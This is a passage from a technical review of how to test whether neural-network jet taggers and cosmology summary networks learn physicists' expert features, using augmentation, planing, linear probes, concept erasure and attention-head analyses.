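Another approach is to discourage use of the side channel. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2025) removes the entire side channel at random during training, so the classifier must sometimes use the concepts alone. Debot and Marra found that this raised SIS only as far as it could rise without reducing accuracy. They got better results by adding a penalty for any difference between the model's normal predictions and its concepts-only predictions. On the celebrity photographs, accuracy for a model with a linear final layer fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Before the penalty was added, several of the largest weights for predicting whether someone was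 young came from the side channel. Afterward, the largest weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair.

Penalizing the learned representation forces the augmented network to rely on expert features, whether or not the original low-level network did. This makes the augmented network easier to understand, but does not improve it as an explanation of the original. The augmented network's accuracy is evidence of whether the expert features are sufficient for the task.

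To explain the low-level network, it would make more sense to remove the expert features at random instead. Whenever they were missing, the prediction error would depend only on the learned representation, and the earlier layers would again receive a strong training signal. An alternative to removal, from Pezeshki and colleagues, is to replace the usual penalty on large weights with one on large logits. In their simplified theory, this stops one feature from suppressing another. On the coloured digits, it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. However, they chose the penalty's strength using the test conditions, so this gain may be hard to match when those conditions are unknown.

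Finally, one can compare the learned representation before and after adding the expert features. Hermann and Lampinen measured how much each network's representations differed for every pair of inputs, then correlated these differences between two networks. The correlation was 0.62 for two networks trained separately to recognise the same shapes, and only 0.41 for textures. A low correlation between h and h′ could therefore come from retraining alone, so the comparison needs a baseline from several low-level networks trained from different random weights.

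A high correlation can also be misleading. In the experiments with easy and hard features, a network trained to report both had a very similar representation to a network trained only on the easy one. An overall comparison can therefore miss the loss of a feature that takes up little of the representation, so it helps to check individual features as well.

Agarwal and colleagues describe none of these safeguards for their jet networks. Their dropout step removes only individual values, not the whole learned representation. The guided search of Faucett and colleagues avoids the problem because it never retrains the low-level network. Agarwal and colleagues had already trained networks with and without expert features, so the easiest check for their method would be to compare those networks' representations.

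## What does it show if adding the features raises accuracy, or does not?

Comparing accuracy with and without the expert features is the simplest test of an augmented network. We need to know whether the raw data contain the features and whether the networks could use them before we can conclude from a rise in accuracy that the low-level network lacked the features, or from no rise that it already had them.

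### What each outcome can mean

Let y be the class of a jet, signal or background. The mutual information I(y; x) measures how much knowing the low-level input x reduces uncertainty about y. With the expert features e, the total becomes

$$I(y;\, x, e) = I(y;\, x) + I(y;\, e \mid x)$$

The last term is what e adds when x is already known. If e is a function of x, this term is zero, so the features cannot raise the best attainable accuracy. If e includes a measurement that x lacks, the term can be positive, and adding e could improve even a perfect low-level network.

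| | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| e is a function of x | The low-level network failed to extract or use something in x | The network already had the information, the features are useless for the task, or training ignored them |
| e contains information absent from x | The new information may explain the whole gain, which says nothing about the learned representation | The new information is useless for the task, or training ignored it |

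Even in the top left cell, a gain in accuracy does not prove that the network failed to extract the information. A low-level network might calculate jet mass in an early layer but use it poorly, so supplying the mass again could still help. The gain might also come from the extra weights in the augmented network. Adding shuffled copies of the features instead would test for that.

Two further checks help distinguish between the three explanations for the top right cell. If the same features improve a weaker network, they are not useless. If shuffling them in the trained augmented network lowers its accuracy, the network uses them.

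### The jet images

The image network of Agarwal and colleagues belongs in the bottom row, because its images lack the flavour information in the added features. Part of the rise in AUC from 0.932 to 0.984 is therefore very probably due to new information. Flavour information reduced the number of misordered pairs per 1,000 by 19 in a network that used only expert features, while the added features reduced it by 52 in the image network. We cannot subtract 19 from 52, because the value of flavour depends on what other information a network has, but 19 is a large enough share that we cannot attribute the whole gain to a failure of the image network.

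A cleaner test would add only features calculated from the processed image after rescaling. Any gain in accuracy that remained under the shuffled-copy control would then belong in the top left cell.

Features such as the number of charged hadrons describe the whole jet, so they can include particles that the particle-list network's list of 20 leaves out. That network therefore may not belong in the top row, although it seems to. Adding the number of charged hadrons and $\tau_2/\tau_1$ did not raise the accuracy of the recurrent network, whose list apparently did not identify charged hadrons at all. This result belongs in the bottom right cell. It cannot show that the network had already learned the features, since at least one of them was not fully available to it.

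### Deep and shallow networks

Physicists used this kind of comparison well before Agarwal and colleagues. In *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014) simulated collisions that produce hypothetical heavy Higgs bosons, and background collisions that produce pairs of top quarks. The low-level input was 21 numbers, mostly the momenta and directions of the particles and jets. The expert features were seven invariant masses, each of which would reveal a particular intermediate particle. Physicists can calculate these masses from the 21 numbers, so the top row of the table applies.

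| Network | AUC, low-level input | AUC, with expert features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 300 units | 0.733 | 0.816 | 0.083 |
| One hidden layer, 10,000 units | 0.790 | 0.841 | 0.051 |
| Three layers | 0.836 | 0.850 | 0.014 |
| Four layers | 0.868 | 0.872 | 0.004 |
| Five layers | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.005 |
| Six layers | 0.888 | 0.893 | 0.005 |

The expert features helped the shallow networks a lot and the deep networks very little. Baldi and colleagues concluded that deep networks were automatically discovering the insight in the features. The shallow networks' improvement makes this argument much stronger, because it shows that the features are useful for the task. The five-layer network reached an AUC of only 0.800 when trained on the features alone, so the features also leave out much of what the low-level input contains.

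*Deep Extreme Feature Extraction* (2016) disputes the conclusion, arguing that the deep network may have failed to exploit the expert features, the low-level input or both, and so reached the same performance either way. The results for different depths support part of this objection. Adding a sixth layer without any expert features raised the AUC by 0.008, more than the features added to the five-layer network. The five-layer network had therefore missed useful information in the raw data, but a test with only these seven features would barely have revealed it. A small gain is weak evidence about whether the network has missed information that the chosen features do not cover.

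Baldi and colleagues also trained networks to calculate the seven masses from the low-level input, and the deep networks did this more accurately than a shallow one. This shows that a deep network can learn to calculate the masses when trained to do so, but a network trained only to classify collisions does not necessarily calculate them.

A second task, which involved hypothetical supersymmetric particles, was less informative. The expert features raised the shallow network's AUC only from 0.867 to 0.875, so they added little even to a network that was poor at complicated calculations. They raised the deep network's AUC from 0.872 to 0.876, but training with dropout, which randomly ignores some units, produced the same improvement without the features. A gain of this size may therefore reflect imperfect training as much as a physical concept the network failed to learn.

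### One feature at a time, without retraining

de Oliveira, Kagan and colleagues (2015), in *Jet-Images*, avoided retraining altogether. They trained networks on images of 25 by 25 cells to distinguish W bosons from ordinary quark and gluon jets. Then they combined each network's output with one expert feature in three steps:

1. Sort the jets into a two-dimensional grid, by network output and by the feature.
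2. Count the signal and background jets in each cell.
3. Use the ratio of the two counts as the new score.

If the new score classifies jets better than the network's output does, the feature contains useful information that the output lacks. The low-level network stays fixed, so adding the feature cannot change what the network has learned.

Adding $\tau_2/\tau_1$ or the angle between the subjets did not improve accuracy. Adding jet mass improved it noticeably, even though the sample included only jets with masses between 65 and 95 GeV. de Oliveira and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned the first two features but not all the useful information in the mass. Another result fits this conclusion. The version of the network that used images with normalised brightness outperformed the version that used unnormalised images, even though their method of normalising blurs the mass.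 The review *Image-Based Jet Analysis* (2020) explains that the network's output was only weakly correlated with mass, so the blurring could do little harm.

Dividing a jet into cells and rotating the image slightly alter the jet's mass. If the added mass was calculated from the original particles, a small part of the gain could therefore come from information that the image had lost. The test also examines only the network's output, which adding the mass could improve even if the network already calculates the mass internally.

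The results without a gain have a different weakness, which de Oliveira and colleagues point out in a footnote. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the class is their product:

$$Y = X_1 X_2$$

$X_1$ alone gives no information about the class, but $X_1$ and $X_2$ together determine it. If a network's output contained neither feature, adding just one would not improve accuracy, while adding both would make the classification perfect. Testing one feature at a time can therefore wrongly suggest that the network has already learned them.

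### Features that are strict functions of the raw data

Guest, Collado and colleagues (2016) designed the data in *Jet Flavor Classification in High-Energy Physics with Deep Neural Networks* so that the top row of the table would apply. Their task was to recognise jets from bottom quarks, using three levels of description for each jet. The lowest level was the tracks of charged particles, with their measurement uncertainties. The second was vertices, the points where particles decayed, which an algorithm found by grouping the tracks. The third was 14 expert features, such as the number of vertices away from the collision. Each higher level was a strict function of the levels below it. The networks accepted at most 15 tracks, but only 0.03% of the jets had more.

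| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Vertices | 0.912 |
| Tracks | 0.916 |
| Expert features | 0.924 |
| Tracks and vertices | 0.929 |
| Tracks, vertices and expert features | 0.939 |

The vertices contain only information that is already in the tracks, yet adding them raised the AUC from 0.916 to 0.929. The statistical uncertainty is at most 0.001, so this is strong evidence that the track network had failed to extract some of the information in the tracks. The expert features alone also outperformed the tracks.

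The table also shows that the expert features had lost or obscured useful information, because adding tracks and vertices to them raised the AUC from 0.924 to 0.939. Guest and colleagues therefore used the expert features as a minimum standard for networks given raw data, not as a measure of the best possible performance. A network that matches the expert features using raw data may still perform well below what that data allows.

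They recommended keeping the expert features. They argued that, besides improving accuracy, the features encourage a network to use well-understood properties of jets and make it less likely to rely on poorly simulated details.

### Removing a feature instead of adding it

When a low-level network is already very accurate, adding a feature can change little. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, proposed the reverse test, which they call data planing after the woodworking technique. It removes the information in a feature m by giving each example the weight

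$$w(x_i) = \frac{1}{C\, p(m_i)}$$

where p is the distribution of m in that example's own class and C is a constant shared by both classes. Suppose 80 of 100 signal jets are heavy and 20 are light, while the background has 20 heavy and 80 light. Weights of 1/80 for heavy signal jets and 1/20 for light ones make the two groups count equally. Doing the same for the background leaves both classes with the same mass distribution, so mass no longer separates them. A new network then trains on the weighted jets, and the fall in its AUC measures how much the feature contributed.

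Chang and colleagues first tried this on points in three dimensions. The signal was concentrated inside a cylinder of radius $r_0$, and its density changed steadily with height z, while the background was uniform. They then looked for a hypothetical heavy particle, the Z′, that decays to an electron and a positron. In the version shown here, the signal differs from the background only in the pair's invariant mass.

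| Task | Linear network AUC | Deep network AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinder, coordinates only | 0.613 | 0.812 |
| Cylinder, radius added | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Cylinder, radius planed away | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| Cylinder, radius and height planed away | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| Z′, momenta only | 0.746 | 0.989 |
| Z′, mass added | 0.939 | 0.989 |
| Z′, mass planed away | 0.506 | 0.494 |

Adding the mass barely changes the deep network's AUC, but removing it by planing, which makes its distribution the same for signal and background, reduces the network to guessing. This fall is much easier to measure than the tiny rise. Unlike adding features, planing also tests whether the removed features were sufficient for the task. If a capable network cannot separate the classes after planing, they were sufficient, because signal and background look alike once those features match.

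The addition test can wrongly suggest that a deep network found something besides the added feature. Planing shows that the deep network here had found nothing besides mass, yet the linear network with the mass added had an AUC of 0.939, well below the deep network's 0.989. The linear network scored lower because it could only accept everything above or below some mass value, while finding a particle requires accepting a narrow range.

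For another version of the Z′, planing away the mass left the linear network with an AUC of 0.627. The network's output correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the electron's and positron's rapidities (a measure of direction along the beams). When Chang and colleagues planed away both the mass and this difference, the AUCs fell to about 0.53. *Beyond $M_{t\bar{t}}$* (2019) also uses planing to measure what networks can learn about pairs of top quarks beyond their combined mass.

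Planing also removes information correlated with the feature. *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers* (2019) found that planing away jet mass eliminated the separating power of one other feature and increased that of another. A network trained on the planed jets had an AUC of 0.778, nearly 11% lower than without planing. That drop reflects the loss of both mass and the information correlated with it, so it does not show that the original network used mass itself.

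Retraining is another reason the test may not show what the original network learned. de Oliveira and colleagues, who introduced the weighting scheme, used it both with and without retraining. After they made the mass, $\tau_2/\tau_1$ and transverse momentum uninformative, their original network still separated some W jets from background, which is direct evidence that it had learned something beyond those three features. A network trained on the weighted jets did considerably better, so it had learned things that the original network had not. The jet pull angle accounted for part of the remaining separation.

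The method works only when the classes overlap. In the toy jets of Agarwal and colleagues, almost no background jet has an angle θ as large as a typical signal jet's, so no practical weights could make the two distributions match. The method is also hard to use with many features, because dividing each of 20 features into ten ranges gives 10²⁰ combinations, nearly all of them empty. Chang and colleagues suggest training a network to estimate the weights instead.

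### Replacing hand-designed algorithms at ATLAS

In 2016, the track network of Guest and colleagues performed worse than expert features. Taggers with low-level input have improved greatly since then. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) describes GN2, a transformer that identifies bottom-quark jets from up to 40 tracks and a few properties of the jet. It replaces a two-stage system in which specialised algorithms examined the tracks and looked for vertices, and then a neural network called DL1d combined their results.

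At a setting that keeps 70% of bottom-quark jets, GN2 improved the rejection of charm-quark jets in real collision data by a factor of 3.5, and the rejection of light-quark and gluon jets by a factor of 1.8. ATLAS replaced expert features here instead of adding them, and also changed the type of network and its training method. Each GN2 network trained on about 260 million simulated jets, compared with 8 million for Guest and colleagues. The improvement shows that the older system as a whole fell short, but not how much of the shortfall came from its hand-designed features.

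GN2 still relies on expert knowledge, but that knowledge now enters through the training targets. Besides identifying the jet, the network must predict which process produced each track and which pairs of tracks share a vertex. The correct answers come from the simulation. When ATLAS trained versions without these two extra tasks, background rejection fell by up to 30%. Restoring either task reversed most of that drop.

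Comparing versions trained with and without the extra tasks is a better test of the top left cell than the comparison with DL1d. All versions receive the same tracks when they classify a jet, so missing input cannot explain the difference. Without the extra tasks, the network did not learn to make full use of the information in those tracks.

Even these networks are not close to their limit. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reviews an ATLAS study that enlarged a tagger from 12 million to 86 million parameters and its training set from 417 million to 7.7 billion jets. Rejection of charm-quark jets improved by up to a factor of 1.8 at strict settings. An expert feature that helps the smaller tagger might therefore do nothing for the larger one. ATLAS's successor to GN2, called GN3, wrongly accepts a little over half as many charm-quark jets. But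 GN3 has both a better design and new inputs, namely neutral particles and additional track measurements, so its gain belongs partly in the bottom row.

### Training a network to add what the experts missed

Cosmologists have turned the comparison into a training method. They map matter and estimate properties of the universe using weak gravitational lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by matter between those galaxies and us. Their standard expert feature is the power spectrum, which measures how strongly a map varies at each angular scale. It captures all the information in a map whose variations are Gaussian, but gravity has pulled matter into clumps that make the variations non-Gaussian, so the power spectrum misses some of the information.

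Makinen, Heavens and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid summary statistics*, keep the power spectrum fixed and train a network to produce additional numbers that complement it. They measure the benefit with Fisher information, which sets a limit on how precisely one can estimate a parameter. If t is the existing summary and x is now the new number from the network, the total is

$$F = F_t + \frac{v^2}{s}, \qquad v = x' - \frac{u\,t'}{\sigma_t^2}, \qquad s = \sigma_x^2 - \frac{u^2}{\sigma_t^2}$$

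for one parameter. The primes show how fast each average changes with the parameter, the σ² terms are the variances of the noise, and u is the covariance of the noise in the two numbers. Suppose t′ and both variances equal 1, so that the existing summary provides one unit of information:

| Response of new number, x′ | Shared noise, u | Information added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
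| 0 | 0.9 | 4.3 |

In the second row, the new number nearly duplicates the old one, so it adds almost nothing. In the third, the new number does not depend on the parameter, so it would be useless alone. But it measures most of the noise in the existing summary, and subtracting that noise makes the estimate far more precise.

In simulated lensing maps, the method of Makinen and colleagues extracted three to eight times as much information as the power spectrum. The power spectrum is computed from the map, so this gain reflects information in the map that the power spectrum leaves out. Including the power spectrum as a fixed summary also makes the network's task easier. A small network trained this way matched much larger ones and needed far fewer simulations.

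*Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results* (2026) extends the approach to maps from a large galaxy survey. It notes that networks with limited training data can struggle to learn even the Gaussian information that a power spectrum captures easily. It describes the network's contribution in terms of conditional mutual information, which is the last term in the equation at the start of this section, with the cosmological parameters in place of the jet's class. *How to evaluate the sufficiency and complementarity of summary statistics* (2025) also proposes using mutual information to assess whether a summary is sufficient and whether two summaries complement each other.

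A small gain in accuracy can suggest that a network has already learned the information in the added feature. *Low-cost neural summaries for cosmological inference* (2026) adds the power spectrum to a summary that networks have already learned. Estimates of the amount of matter in the universe and of how strongly it clumps improved by only about 7%, and the paper concludes that the neural summary already captured most of the information in the power spectrum. This conclusion is more secure than most drawn from a small gain, because the power spectrum is informative on its own. The analysis also combined two finished summaries, so the small gain can't be due to a network failing to use the power spectrum during training.

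## Does the low-level network itself encode and use the expert features?

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing networks' outputs or from an augmented network that retraining has changed. Researchers can also examine the low-level network directly by recording the numbers it computes for each jet, checking which expert features those numbers encode, and altering some of the numbers to see whether the output changes.

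In an early attempt, *Do graph neural networks learn traditional jet substructure?*, Mokhtar, Kansal and Duarte (2022) used relevance propagation to trace the relevance in ParticleNet back to the links between neighbouring particles. In a trained top-quark tagger, the five most relevant links joined particles farther apart in top-quark jets than in ordinary jets. They also divided every jet into three subjets and found that more of the relevant links ran between different subjets in top-quark jets than in ordinary ones. Ten untrained networks showed no such difference, so the pattern came from training.

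They concluded that the network uses the number of subjets. But a jet's mass also depends mainly on pairs of particles that are far apart, so a network that calculated only the mass might produce the same pattern. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a test for each feature.

### Reading a feature out and taking it away

A linear probe predicts an expert feature from a weighted sum of the numbers in the learned representation:

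$$\hat e(x) = w\cdot h(x) + b$$

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on some jets and test the prediction on others. The usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (e_n-\hat e_n)^2}{\sum_n (e_n-\bar e)^2}$$

where $\bar e$ is the feature's average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The low-level network stays fixed, so a high score is direct evidence that it encodes the feature. A low score is weaker evidence, because the network may encode the feature in a way that a weighted sum cannot read.

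One test of whether the network also uses the feature is ablation, which sets some of its internal numbers to zero or to their average. This works well for a distinct component of the network, but a feature is often spread over many numbers. Linear concept erasure instead removes only the directions in the representation that correlate with the feature. One version, called LEACE, replaces h with

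$$r(h) = h - W^{+}PW(h-\mu)$$

μ is the average representation, and W transforms the representation so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P then picks out the directions that correlate with the feature, and $W^{+}$ undoes the transformation. After the erasure, no linear probe can predict the feature better than always guessing its average, at least on the jets used to fit the erasure.

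In an invented example, the representation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and jet mass (suitably rescaled) equals $0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$. A probe reads the mass perfectly. For a jet with $h = (2, 1)$, erasing mass gives $(0.8, -0.6)$. The effect on the output depends on what the final layer does:

| Output | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| $0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$ | 2 | 0 |
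| $0.8h_1 - 0.6h_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$ | 2 | 0.8 |

All three networks encode mass equally well, but the one in the middle row does not use it. If $h_1$ is the number of particles, the network in the bottom row only counts particles, yet erasing mass changes its output because mass and particle number are correlated. Erasure can therefore show that a network uses mass or something correlated with it, but not which.

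### What 64 numbers contain in a quark-gluon tagger

Vent and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in ParticleNet-Lite's 64-number representation. This method finds the direction in which the numbers vary most from jet to jet, then the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. They then trained small classifiers on the leading components to separate quark jets from gluon jets.

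| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0.879 |
| Components 1 and 2 | 0.888 |
| Components 1, 2 and 3 | 0.891 |
| Components 1, 2 and 5 | 0.896 |
| Components 1 to 5 | 0.901 |
| Full tagger | 0.902 |

Five components are enough to recover almost all of the tagger's performance, and three of them have a fairly clear meaning:

- Component 1 follows the number of particles. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.95, which rises to 0.96 when a measure of the variety of particle types is included.
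- Component 2 follows the radial shape of the jet. Its correlation with jet width is about 0.84 after subtracting the part of the width that follows from particle number.
- Component 3 follows fragmentation, or how evenly the particles share the momentum. The correlation is about 0.64 for a standard measure, adjusted in the same way, and 0.68 for the best formula that Vent and colleagues found by trying various combinations.

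Component 4 matched no single feature, and component 5 was related to the share of the energy that charged particles carry.

The components are ordered by how much they vary, not by how useful they are. Adding fragmentation to the first two components raises the AUC by only 0.003, while adding component 5 raises it by 0.008. The three components with clear meanings misorder 109 signal-background pairs per 1,000. The full tagger misorders 98, and its advantage comes from directions that are harder to interpret.

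The classifiers were also new, so they show what information the components contain but not how the tagger's final layers use it. A more direct test would replace everything except the five components with its average and run the original final layers.

Vent and colleagues applied the five directions found with Pythia to jets simulated with Herwig. Together, the directions had an AUC of 0.829, almost the same as directions fitted to Herwig jets. But the AUC of component 1 alone fell from 0.879 on Pythia jets to 0.641 on Herwig jets, while that of component 2 rose from 0.634 to 0.801. The set of five seems to carry over between simulations better than the meaning of each direction.

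### Scores and formulas for named features

Vent and colleagues then trained small networks on named features and calculated the features' Shapley (SHAP) scores. With four standard features, narrow jets got scores that favored gluons, although quark jets are usually narrower. SHAP varies width independently of particle number, but in real jets the two rise together. Replacing width with a ratio that hardly depends on particle number gave a sensible score and raised the AUC from 0.863 to 0.872.

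With three nearly uncorrelated features, particle number ranked first, as it did in the component analysis. This agreement is only mild confirmation, because Vent and colleagues chose the three features to match the components.

They also used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces a network's output. Starting from seven features, it found this approximation for the probability that a jet came from a quark:

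$$0.89\tanh^3\!\left(\frac{0.008\,C^2}{D^2(C-0.29)^2} - 0.008\,S\,r + \frac{0.56}{n}\right) + 0.061$$

Here n is the number of particles, in hundreds, and C measures how energy is spread over pairs of particles. D is high when a few particles carry most of the momentum, S measures the variety of particle types, and r is the ratio that replaced width. The last term in the brackets falls from 1.9 for 30 particles to 0.9 for 60, so jets with many particles look more like gluon jets.

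The formula has an AUC of 0.874, well below the tagger's 0.902. Another network with the same seven features reached 0.884, so the formula does not capture all the useful information even in those features. Vent and colleagues fitted it to a small network trained on the features, not to ParticleNet-Lite, so it shows what the features can do and describes the tagger only indirectly. Five searches also produced five different formulas with the same AUC, so the formula's terms are not unique.

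### Two-subjet features in a three-subjet task

Rai and Ganguly probed a small Particle Transformer trained to recognise top quarks, whose jets usually have three subjets. They compared energy correlators, which combine the momenta of groups of particles with the angles between them. $C_2$ and $D_2$ test for two subjets, while $C_3$ and $N_3$ test for three. The table shows how well a linear probe could read each feature before the attention layers, which combine information from different particles, and at the point in the network where the probe read it best.

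| Feature | Designed to detect | $R^2$ before attention layers | Highest $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_2$ | two subjets | 0.670 | 0.945 |
| $D_2$ | two subjets | 0.639 | 0.845 |
| $N_3$ | three subjets | 0.374 | 0.804 |
| $C_3$ | three subjets | 0.303 | 0.672 |
| $\tau_3/\tau_2$ | three subjets | 0.310 | 0.581 |
| Jet mass | | 0.862 | 0.972 |

The two-subjet features were easier to read than the ones designed for the task. Rai and Ganguly suggest that the network learned an easier way to recognise a top quark, by detecting the W boson produced when the quark decays. The W boson produces two of the three subjets.

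The scores before the attention layers make this less convincing. A probe could already read much of $C_2$ and most of the jet mass before any particles had exchanged information. The order reverses when the features are ranked by improvement, with gains of 0.43 for $N_3$, 0.37 for $C_3$, 0.28 for $C_2$ and 0.21 for $D_2$. The attention layers may do more to extract three-subjet information, even though it remains harder for a probe to read.

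Rai and Ganguly's analysis of the attention layers also points towards three subjets. Each layer has several attention heads, which set how much information each particle receives from the others. In four of the six most important heads, the difference in attention between top-quark and ordinary jets was larger for three-particle patterns than for two-particle ones. Rai and Ganguly suggest that the network uses three-particle patterns to set its attention but mainly stores two-particle information afterwards. Erasing $C_2$ and $N_3$ separately would help test this.

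They also showed that an earlier layer may store information in a form that later layers cannot use. When they applied the tagger's final classifier directly to the output of the fourth attention layer, the classifier ranked most pairs in the wrong order, with an AUC of 0.111. A new linear probe at the same point reached 0.977. The class information was present, but the network still had to convert it into a form that its final classifier could use.

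### Six attention heads

To find which attention heads matter most, Rai and Ganguly switched off each of the network's 16 heads in turn. They then kept the six whose removal hurt performance most and switched off the other ten. This lowered the AUC from 0.979 to 0.953, which is 97.3% of its original value.

That percentage overstates how well the reduced network performs, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The reduced network misorders 47 pairs per 1,000, compared with 21 for the full network. Rai and Ganguly also tried 200 random sets of six heads, and eight did at least as well as the chosen set, which puts it at the 96th percentile. If the sample is representative, about 320 of the 8,008 possible sets would do at least as well, so the chosen set is good but far from unique.

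Rai and Ganguly then used path patching to work out how the heads depend on each other. They corrupted each jet by replacing its particles with those of another jet, then copied one head's output from the original run into the corrupted run. If L is the average log-odds that a jet came from a top quark, the head's direct effect is

$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupt}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

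A head in the first layer had an effect of 4.25, three heads in the second layer had negative effects, and one in the last layer had an effect of 0.71. Rai and Ganguly describe these as a source, relays and a readout.

The denominator, however, is only 0.021 − 0.089 = −0.068. An effect of 4.25 is therefore a shift of about 0.29 in the average log-odds, whereas top-quark and background jets differ by about 6. The effects kept the same signs under a milder form of corruption, but the proposed roles are inferred from small changes in an average.

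### Equally good taggers with different contents

If equally accurate networks encode different features, at least some of those features cannot be necessary for the task. *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) found such a case with five top-quark taggers. Three of them are designed to keep the output the same when the jet is viewed from a moving frame of reference. But a particle's pseudorapidity, which describes its direction relative to the beams, changes with the frame.

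| Tagger | AUC | $R^2$ for pseudorapidity | $R^2$ for jet mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-GATr (frame-independent) | 0.9869 | 0.00 | 0.983 |
| L-GATr-slim (frame-independent) | 0.9867 | 0.00 | 0.953 |
| LLoCa-T (frame-independent) | 0.9867 | −0.01 | 0.993 |
| Particle Transformer | 0.9857 | 0.29 | 0.981 |
| Standard transformer | 0.9856 | 0.15 | 0.990 |

The two ordinary transformers encode some information about pseudorapidity, while the other three don't and perform slightly better. This information may be left over from the input. A higher probe score for jet mass doesn't go with higher accuracy either. L-GATr-slim and LLoCa-T have the same AUC, although a probe leaves about 5% of the variation in mass unexplained in one and less than 1% in the other.

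Ablation is also hard to interpret, because a large fall in performance can reflect disruption to later layers as well as lost information. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar trained L-GATr three times and removed the same type of internal information from each version. The AUC fell by 0.22, 0.24 and 0.81. The last fall left an AUC of about 0.18, so the network ranked most pairs of examples from the two classes in reverse order. Much of the class information must have survived, but the later layers no longer used it correctly.

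Another approach is to check whether a network combines particles in the same way as an expert feature does. Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, used the two-point energy correlator

$$e_2 = \sum_{i<j} z_i z_j\,\theta_{ij}$$

where each pair of particles contributes the product of its momentum shares and the angle between them. They made small random changes to a jet, fitted a smooth function to the resulting changes in the tagger's output, and used its derivatives to measure how strongly each pair interacted. For jets with two subjets, the pairs' interactions in a Particle Transformer had a rank correlation of about 0.3 with their contributions to $e_2$. The correlation was weaker for groups of three particles, and close to zero for pairs in a standard transformer.

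The most accurate Particle Transformer classified 82.8% of jets correctly and the most accurate standard transformer 81.9%, so the standard transformer did nearly as well without any visible alignment. However, the smooth function described the standard transformer's behaviour less accurately, which may have hidden some of the correlation. The Particle Transformer also receives the angles between particles as inputs, so some alignment is unsurprising. A correlation of 0.3 is far too weak to show that the network calculates $e_2$.

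### Erasing all the known features

Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, applied concept erasure to a public version of the Particle Transformer, which sorts simulated jets into ten classes using only the particles' momenta, energies and directions. It classified 74.6% of 50,000 test jets correctly.

Neeraj and Sarkar erased 108 expert features from the 128-number jet representation just before the final classifier. The features were 101 energy flow polynomials (on a logarithmic scale), jet mass with and without grooming, jet width, $\tau_2/\tau_1$, $\tau_3/\tau_2$, the number of particles, and a measure of how unevenly the particles share the momentum. Many of these features overlap, so erasing all 108 removed only 17 directions. For comparison, they also separately removed 999 random subspaces of the same size.

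| Features erased | Accuracy afterwards | Average for random subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| All 108 | 0.413 | 0.699 |
| 101 energy flow polynomials | 0.494 | 0.718 |
| $\tau_2/\tau_1$ | 0.576 | 0.692 |
| Number of particles | 0.602 | 0.693 |
| $\tau_3/\tau_2$ | 0.623 | 0.692 |
| True class, as a check | 0.094 | 0.724 |

Removing features from the network gives much stronger evidence that it uses them than a probe can. Removing the known features does far more damage than removing the same number of random directions, with the low-level network's weights unchanged. Erasing the true class reduces accuracy to the level of random guessing, as expected. Erasing the jet's direction around the beams, which should not matter for the classification, does no more damage than many of the random erasures.

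Erasing jet mass alone reduced performance by 0.268, but a probe could still detect some information about mass afterwards. Neeraj and Sarkar had decided in advance not to draw conclusions from incomplete erasures, so they made no claim about mass from this test.

### Why these numbers are only bounds

Linear erasure leaves non-linear information behind, so the remaining accuracy of 0.413 need not come from physics that the experts missed. Suppose that equal numbers of jets have masses of 60, 80 and 100 GeV, and that one component of the representation is 1 for jets at 80 GeV and 0 for the others. That component depends entirely on mass but has no linear correlation with it, so erasing mass linearly leaves it unchanged, and the network could still use it to recognise W bosons by their mass.

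Something like this may have happened when Neeraj and Sarkar erased all 108 features. The network then recognised W and Z bosons about as well as it did after a random erasure. Neeraj and Sarkar therefore treat 0.413 as an upper bound on what the network achieves with information other than those features.

Erasure can also remove too much, as in the bottom row of the invented example. If the network uses an unknown feature that correlates with known ones, erasing the known ones removes part of the unknown one. The final classifier may also perform poorly on the altered representation. Both effects lower the remaining accuracy, so 0.413 is not a strict upper bound either.

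Neeraj and Sarkar trained classifiers on the 108 features alone. The best of them, a neural network, reached an accuracy of 0.600, which is 0.146 below the tagger's. They call this gap an upper estimate of what the tagger gains from other information, because more training data or a better design might narrow it. Doubling the classifier's training set to 200,000 jets had raised its accuracy by 0.007.

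But the gap could also understate how much other information the tagger uses. If the tagger misses some of the information in the 108 features, other information has to offset that loss before the tagger can outperform the classifier that uses them. The comparison tests whether the features are sufficient, not whether the two classifiers make the same decisions.

### Looking for units that represent one concept

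A sparse autoencoder tries to break a network's internal numbers into separate concepts. It rewrites them as a sum of learned directions $d_j$,

$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

and allows only a few of the amounts $z_j$ to differ from zero at a time. The hope is that each unit j will stand for one recognisable thing, such as a high jet mass. Neeraj and Sarkar trained autoencoders with 1,024 or 4,096 units on the numbers that the Particle Transformer computes for each particle. They required a unit to pass three tests:

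- removing it changes the tagger's output more than removing comparable control directions
- its activity follows a known feature more closely than that of control units
- a very similar unit appears when the autoencoder is trained again from different random weights

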